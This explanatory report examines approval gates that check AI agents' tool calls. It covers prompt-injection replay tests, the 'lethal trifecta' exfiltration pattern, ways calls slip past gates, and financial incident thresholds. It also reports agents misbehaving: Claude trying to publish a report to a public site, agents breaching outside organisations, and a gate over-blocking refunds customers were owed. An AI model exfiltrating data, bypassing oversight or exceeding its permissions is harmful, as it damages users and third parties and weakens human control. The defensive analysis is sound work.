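The gate classifies calls without a language model, so the same call always gets the same class under the same settings. It gave the expected class in all 738 checks. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected classes from the gate's own rules, so the checks show that the program follows those rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

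### Why tool makers' labels aren't enough

A gate could save a lot of work by relying on the labels that tool makers supply. The Model Context Protocol has four yes-or-no labels for a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a tool has no labels, the default is the worst case on all four. According to Model Context Protocol, many servers supply no labels. The July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires agent products to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

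Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that reach external systems became R4. Of the remaining tools, those that can destroy something became R3 and the others became R1. No combination of labels produces R2, because no label covers refunds or other compensation.

Classes based on the makers' labels differed from the registry's classes for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the gate requests approval. Using the labels would add requests for 41 tools and remove them for 20, including ten that their makers label read-only but the registry lists as R4.

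These differences don't prove the labels are wrong, because the registry is a draft and matched Sufi's ratings for only 75 of 148 tools. A gate that used his ratings would also ask about nearly every tool the registry puts in R1.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the gate on recordings of an agent doing simulated office work, banking, travel booking and customer service. In 949 of the 2,158 runs, the designers of the original tests had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the 47 to a particular action.

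| Rule | Harmful actions it would have asked about | Requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| The gate | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The gate, treating web pages as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

All eleven extra catches depend on how the gate treats web reading. Fetching a page sends its address to the site's owner, and a hijacked agent can put private data in that address. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate therefore treats a web visit as R4 unless the operator has approved the site. Without that rule, the gate catches no more than the simple write rule does, so the five classes added almost nothing.

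The gate also didn't reduce the number of requests. It would have triggered a request for 22% of the calls in ordinary runs, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. Saving the prior state removed only one request from the ordinary runs, because only one of their file edits qualified.

A catch in this test means only that the gate would have asked someone to approve the action. If people refused as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did (13.6%), they would stop about four attacks in 29 requests. All 29 cases were attacks, so the test doesn't show whether the gate would catch a mistake that no attacker caused, like the one at PocketOS.

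All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models can be much harder to hijack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models, even with permission checks off, so a gate would have had few attacks to stop. A gate made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% when a second agent reviewed risky requests. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

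### Searching for a way back

*POLAR*, from October 2026, describes a gate that searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo the agent's proposed call. If it finds none that is good enough, it blocks the call.

Someone first has to write down, for each tool, which call reverses it and what the reversal would lose. Before the agent changes anything, the gate reads the current state of the system and searches this list. When an undo step only compensates for the change, its score is:

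score = w × (1 − loss)

Here w is the list author's confidence in the entry, and loss is the share of the effect that remains after the undo. Both range from 0 to 1. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and business. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The table shows the scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

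| Model | Airline, without and with POLAR | Shop, without and with POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 |

Weaker models probably gained on the airline tasks because they proposed more wrong changes, so blocking changes helped them more. On the shop tasks, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have been entitled to request. It blocked 1,745 calls in all, but nobody checked how many would have done harm, so the scores don't measure prevented harm.

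There is no evidence yet that searching for an undo sequence works better than refusing nearly everything. In a follow-up test on the airline tasks, one version of the gate accepted only exact reversals. The airline's list contains none, so that version refused almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

### One flight change through both gates

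Suppose an airline's agent proposes to move a passenger from a Tuesday flight to a Wednesday flight that costs $60 more. The scores below are invented.

| Step | Waghmare and Sufi's gate | POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how to undo the change | The airline's registry entry says whether the passenger can move back and at what cost | The list says that a second flight change can restore the Tuesday flight, minus the fare difference |
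| Use the prior state | Saving the old booking doesn't make the call R1, because the copy can't reserve the old seat | The gate reads the current booking to see what it would have to restore |
| Judge the call | R2 if the airline guarantees the return for a known fee; R3 if it depends on staff finding a seat; R4 if the tool has no entry | With w = 0.95, a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and a loss of 0.4 scores 0.57 |
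| Decide | Ask a person in all three cases | Allow at 0.855, refuse at 0.57 |

In the POLAR tests, flight changes were among the calls the gate blocked most often. If the agent's plan also included emailing the passenger a certificate, that step would score zero and the gate would block the whole plan.

POLAR doesn't test the undo sequence before allowing a call. If an agent moves a passenger from Tuesday to Wednesday and another customer then buys the last Tuesday seat, the agent can't restore the original booking. Neither gate can determine whether the passenger wanted to fly on Wednesday, but a person asked to approve the change can check. POLAR also has a mode that asks for consent, but its developers withheld the comparison with the other modes because their records conflicted.

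*MemTX* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which an agent acts on a belief it hasn't settled. Its gate holds an irreversible call, such as a refund, until the agent has either committed or dropped the belief that the customer is eligible. The gate lets reversible calls through unchecked.

### Where gates fail

A gate has little information for classifying calls to **general-purpose tools**. A browser click can look almost the same to the gate whether the button says "Save draft" or "Send", and a shell command can run a program the gate has never examined. The gate must then request approval for nearly every use, let some dangerous ones through, or rely on a language model's judgement. Browser and computer tools account for most of the growth in action tools, so this weakness matters more as agents spread. A gate also can't check calls that bypass it, such as the direct call to a hosting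 company's API in the PocketOS case.

**Harm spread over several calls** can get past a gate that checks each call separately. Model Context Protocol describes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, sees untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. Someone who controls the untrusted content can combine the three to steal the data, even if each tool looks safe. Waghmare and Sufi's rule about web visits addresses part of this problem by tracking what the agent has read. But tracking one agent's session isn't enough when several agents work together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole system, because a group of agents may be able to do things no single agent can.

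**Restoring the old state can erase a colleague's work**, as it did with the text files and dropped table described earlier. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git. An agent saved a change to a project's history, and then a colleague saved another. The command for going back one step removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's in place.

A safer undo first checks that the agent's change is still there. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address from Oak Street to Elm Street. The undo command should restore Oak Street only if the record still contains Elm Street. If a colleague has since entered Pine Street, the command does nothing, and a person has to resolve the conflict. This kind of check preserved the later value every time in Waghmare and Sufi's small database test. But they supplied the check themselves, and the gate doesn't include it.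 They also made the changes one after another, so the test doesn't cover cases where a colleague saves an edit while the undo is running.

A backup can't undo a disclosure, so the only protection is to stop it beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore doesn't let operators lower the class assigned to disclosures. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

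### What agent products do by default

Claude Code relies mainly on a model to judge which actions to block. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions. In this mode, a classifier model is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives the project's current state so it can consider what would be lost. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". When a script runs Claude Code without a person present, it defaults to manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval.

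OpenAI's Codex relies more on where an action takes place. According to OpenAI, as of May 2026 it worked freely inside a sandbox that included the user's project folder, with network access off, and asked the user before going beyond these limits. Users could choose to send these requests to a second agent instead. OpenAI says a separate agent should decide because an agent trying to finish a task has an incentive to treat an approval request as an obstacle.

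OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the second agent doesn't check routine actions that the sandbox already allows, so an agent could overwrite the only copy of a file in the project folder without review. For outside tools, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex will always ask for approval before calling a tool that its maker has labelled destructive. This guarantee doesn't cover destructive tools that lack the label.

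Neither product's default depends on whether the user has a tested way to restore the earlier state. Companies can partly compensate with their own rules. In Claude Code, a rule requiring approval for a particular command still applies in auto mode, so a company can require a person to approve its few irreversible commands without bringing back all the other prompts.

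## Detecting when delegated stakes make a serious accident likely

A company can require approval for its agent's riskiest commands and still have more accidents than before if the agent is doing far more work. The likelihood of a serious accident depends on how many chances the agent gets to cause one, how often it makes mistakes and how much the company lets it put at risk.

### Expected loss

A simple way to combine these is to estimate the average cost of irreversible mistakes:

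expected loss per month = actions × irreversible share × error rate × average loss per error

The error rate here is the share of irreversible actions that are wrong. In the table, the 0.8% comes from Anthropic's sample of tool calls, and the other inputs are invented.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Irreversible share | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Irreversible actions | 8,000 | 40,000 |
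| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Irreversible errors | 8 | 40 |
| Expected loss, at $500 per error | $4,000 | $20,000 |

The number of irreversible errors rises fivefold even though the irreversible share halves. To keep the expected loss at $4,000, the company would have to cut the error rate to 0.02% or the average loss to $100.

The company can count its agent's actions from its own logs, but the error rate is harder to estimate. Public collections such as the one by Kumar and colleagues don't give an error rate, because they leave out the actions that went well. The company could check a random sample of irreversible actions, but if the error rate were 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no errors about 37% of the time.

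### How an average hides a disaster

Suppose 7,990 of the 8,000 irreversible actions are emails, where a mistake costs $10, and the other ten are transfers, where a mistake costs $1 million. With an error rate of 0.1% for both, the expected loss is about $80 a month from emails and $10,000 from transfers. But in 99 months out of 100, no transfer goes wrong and the company loses about $80. If it judged its risk by an ordinary month, it would underestimate its expected loss by a factor of about 126.

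The chance of a disaster is often more useful than the average loss. If an agent takes n actions that could each cause a disaster, and each has an independent chance p of doing so, then:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At ten transfers a month, or 120 a year, the chance of losing $1 million within the year is 11%. At 100 transfers a month, it is 70%. The chance passes 50% at about 58 transfers a month, so a company that knew its error rate could work out in advance how many transfers would make such a loss more likely than not.

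### What a clean record can rule out

Nobody knows the exact rate of an accident that hasn't happened yet, but statisticians have a shortcut for setting an upper limit, called the rule of three. It asks how high the rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a completely clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 8,000 independent actions without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the company can't tell that from this record. If the agent then took 40,000 such actions a month, a rate of 1 in 2,700 would mean about 15 disasters a month. To rule out any rate above one in a million, the company would need 3 million irreversible actions without a disaster, which would take about 31 years at 8,000 a month.

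Most real records are weaker evidence than this, because the rule assumes that the actions are alike and independent. Thousands of correct emails are little evidence about transfers, and ten correct transfers leave open an error rate of up to 26%. A new model or permission may also change the risk and make the earlier record less relevant. Actions with a shared cause count as one trial. For example, the 2,000 wrong refunds sent by the agent at the invented garden-tool shop all came from one misread date format.

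A company has other evidence, such as tests on known hazards and limits built into its software. If the payment system blocks any transfer above $1,000, a single transfer can't lose $1 million, however short the agent's record is.

### When many firms use the same model

Agent errors at different companies can also share a cause. The table uses 100 hypothetical firms, each with a 1% chance every month of an agent error that costs $1 million. It compares the outcomes when the errors are independent and when they all come from one fault in a model that every firm uses.

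| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per month, all firms | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a month with no errors | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of a year with no errors | About 1 in 170,000 | 89% |
| Chance that ten or more firms fail in the same month | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |

The average loss is the same, but a shared fault causes losses of $100 million at once. The shared fault also usually looks safer, since a regulator would probably see no accidents in a year. Under the rule of three, that year counts as 12 monthly trials, not 1,200.

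Stein similarly argues in *How are AI agents used?* that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, so one bad update could cause simultaneous failures in finance or critical infrastructure. The closest precedent, which didn't involve an AI agent, came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world within hours.

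Qu and colleagues found that the software around a model also affects how often it oversteps, so firms using the same model won't always fail together. Real risks probably lie between the two columns. But even a small shared risk makes the worst case much more likely. If a tenth of each firm's 1% risk came from a common fault, the chance of all 100 firms failing together would be about 1.2% a year, compared with practically zero if their errors were independent.

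Agents could also cause harm together without any of them making a mistake. If thousands of agents read the same worrying news about a bank and withdraw their users' savings, they could cause a bank run, even if each is acting sensibly for its user. Stein acknowledges that such risks are mostly theoretical so far.

The largest loss an agent is permitted to cause can matter more than the average loss, partly because agents at different firms can fail together. Nobody can predict how many will, but if each firm's agent can lose at most $10,000, 100 firms can lose at most $1 million in total. The largest loss also matters more when a firm has small reserves. A company with $300,000 in reserve can absorb a thousand $10 mistakes, which cost $10,000 in total. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost but could bankrupt the company.

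### Five things to watch in a deployment

A company can observe some signs of growing stakes before anything goes wrong. The table applies five of them to the invented garden-tool shop.

| What to observe | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss one credential allows | None, because the agent only reads a copy of the orders | $100,000 in refunds through the payment credential; the whole order database through the token |
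| Spending cap | No access to payments | $50 per order, with no total |
| Actions reaching outsiders | None | Up to 2,000 customers emailed in a night |
| Time until a person reviews an action | Reviewed before it runs | Up to 12 hours |
| Tested recovery time | A minute, to make a new copy | Unknown, because nobody has tried restoring the live database |

**The largest loss one credential allows** is the most direct measure of delegated stakes. For payments, it is the total spending cap, or the money available if there is no cap. For a database, it is the cost of losing everything the credential can delete that isn't in a separate backup.

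The worst-case figure is more useful for spotting changes and for comparison with what the company could survive than as a warning by itself, because the worst case is nearly always alarming. A payroll clerk, for example, could send everyone's wages to the wrong account, and companies accept that risk. The figure can also be wrong, as at PocketOS, where Crane didn't know that his token could delete a volume. Testing a credential on a disposable copy of the system is safer than relying on its description.

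**Spending caps** are easy to record, and a company can count how often people raise them. But a cap on each agent doesn't limit the number of agents. Ten agents with a daily budget of $1,000 each can spend $300,000 in a 30-day month. A cap also has no effect on harm that doesn't involve spending, such as publishing customers' addresses. If a cap is so low that it interrupts ordinary work every day, people may raise it far higher than they need to.

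**Actions that reach outsiders** matter because the company running the agent can't undo them alone, and because the people affected never chose to use the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. These organisations bore some of the consequences of permissions that other companies had set.

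Most actions that reach outsiders are harmless, so a simple count of them would rise whenever a shop sent more delivery notices. A better measure would count payments, disclosures and changes to other people's systems separately from routine messages, and would record the largest number of people that one instruction could affect.

**Time to human review** shows how long a mistake can continue or multiply. An agent that sends one wrong refund a minute will send 720 if review takes 12 hours, but only 15 if someone checks every 15 minutes. However, a timestamp shows that someone opened the review, not that they paid attention, and most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse a dangerous command. Review also comes too late when an action does all its harm immediately.

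**Tested recovery time** is how long the company took to restore its system in its latest rehearsal, recorded with any data it failed to recover. A rehearsal can reveal that a backup is incomplete or that only the hosting company can reach it. This measure's main weakness is that people rehearse the failures they expect. A team that practises restoring one database may be unprepared for an agent that deletes both the database and the account holding its backups.

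Rehearsing may not be enough for the most important financial firms. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asks whether they need a completely separate system to switch to, or the ability to rebuild their core systems from nothing. She raises this mainly because of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the same preparations would help after an agent's mistake.

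None of the five measures gives a probability, but the changes in the table would have given the shop's owner good reason to set a limit on total refunds, even without knowing the agent's error rate.

### Incident thresholds already in law

Several laws already define when an incident is serious enough to report. They cover different organisations, and most apply only after harm has occurred.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
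|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
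| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | The same kinds of incident | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major incidents involving their computer systems | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |

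An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The listed high-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and safety components of critical infrastructure. They would usually not include an ordinary shopping or coding agent.

DORA's thresholds are the most precise. An incident is normally major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two further criteria, such as costs above €100,000, more than two hours of downtime for a critical service, or effects on more than 10% of the service's clients. A successful malicious intrusion that may cause data loss can be enough without a second criterion. Smaller incidents can also count together as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause and happen at least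 twice within six months. This last rule suits agents well because one misunderstanding can produce many small losses.

If a European bank's agent sent €150,000 to the wrong customers, and the bank suspended a critical payment service for three hours to stop it, the incident would pass DORA's thresholds for cost and downtime. But DORA covers events that compromise the security of a firm's computer systems, and the bank might argue that its systems worked correctly and carried out a mistaken but authorised instruction. It is unclear whether supervisors would accept this.

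SB 53 has a much higher threshold. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting further training. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. An agent that broke into another company without injuring anyone would often fit none of the four.

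The PocketOS deletion would probably not have triggered a report under any of these laws. PocketOS wasn't a European financial firm, its booking software wasn't a listed high-risk use, and nobody reported an injury. The harm to property was probably not serious enough either, since Railway recovered the data. High thresholds keep regulators from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but they also leave unreported the smaller accidents that could show whether the danger is growing.

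According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority confirmed in October that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a final check stops 99 of every 100 dangerous transfers, there will be 99 near-misses for every accident, so regulators could learn how often agents attempt such transfers much sooner than they would from accidents alone. But an increase in reported near-misses could mean either that agents have become more dangerous or that firms have become better at catching dangerous actions.

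### The Bank of England's work on agent payments

The Bank of England and the UK's AI Security Institute began working together in 2025 on the risks that advanced agents could pose to financial stability. Stein's monitoring of public agent tools is part of this work. The Bank has reason to start early, because risks are hard to address once the whole financial system uses a technology.

Stein proposes following up the tool counts with four measures of what agents actually do:

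- their share of all transactions
- how concentrated their activity is in particular markets or periods
- how closely their actions move together
- early signs that they are putting payment systems or markets under stress.

The second and third measures matter because an overall share can be misleading. Agents might make only 2% of a country's payments over a year but 40% of withdrawals from one bank in the hour after a rumour. Stein also calls for research into the level of concentration at which one failure would set off others. Nobody appears to have published such a threshold for agent payments.

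To use any of these measures, the Bank needs to know which payments come from agents. AP2's signed mandates could identify them, but an agent that operates a bank's website through a browser may look like the customer. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA has asked firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent and what it has permission to do. It also wants them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents, and what liabilities this could create.

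The evidence suggests that agents don't yet threaten the financial system as a whole. On 1 April, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would pose systemic risk, though the risk could grow rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. In her June speech, Breeden added that people still made most purchases themselves after an agent had recommended something.

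In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of the 105 financial firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents by October, mainly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500. Those firms don't represent the whole sector, and the survey doesn't show how much money their agents could move. The committee returned to the subject in November and examined what could happen if many agents responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

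The Bank is also experimenting with simulations, alongside Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of trading agents make them move together. Breeden suggests that this work could explore market-wide circuit breakers, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash. She thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything agents do. If she is right, automatic limits would have to provide much of the protection. Simulations can help set those limits only if the simulated agents behave like the ones firms use.

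In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for the Bank's staff, Denton (2025) argues that payment systems offer "reversible chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling agents. For example, a bank could suspend an agent's card when its spending looks strange and restore it an hour later if nothing was wrong. This wouldn't work for an agent that pays in stablecoins from its own wallet, because no bank handles the transfer. Monitoring only banks and cards could therefore miss some of the payments that are hardest to reverse.
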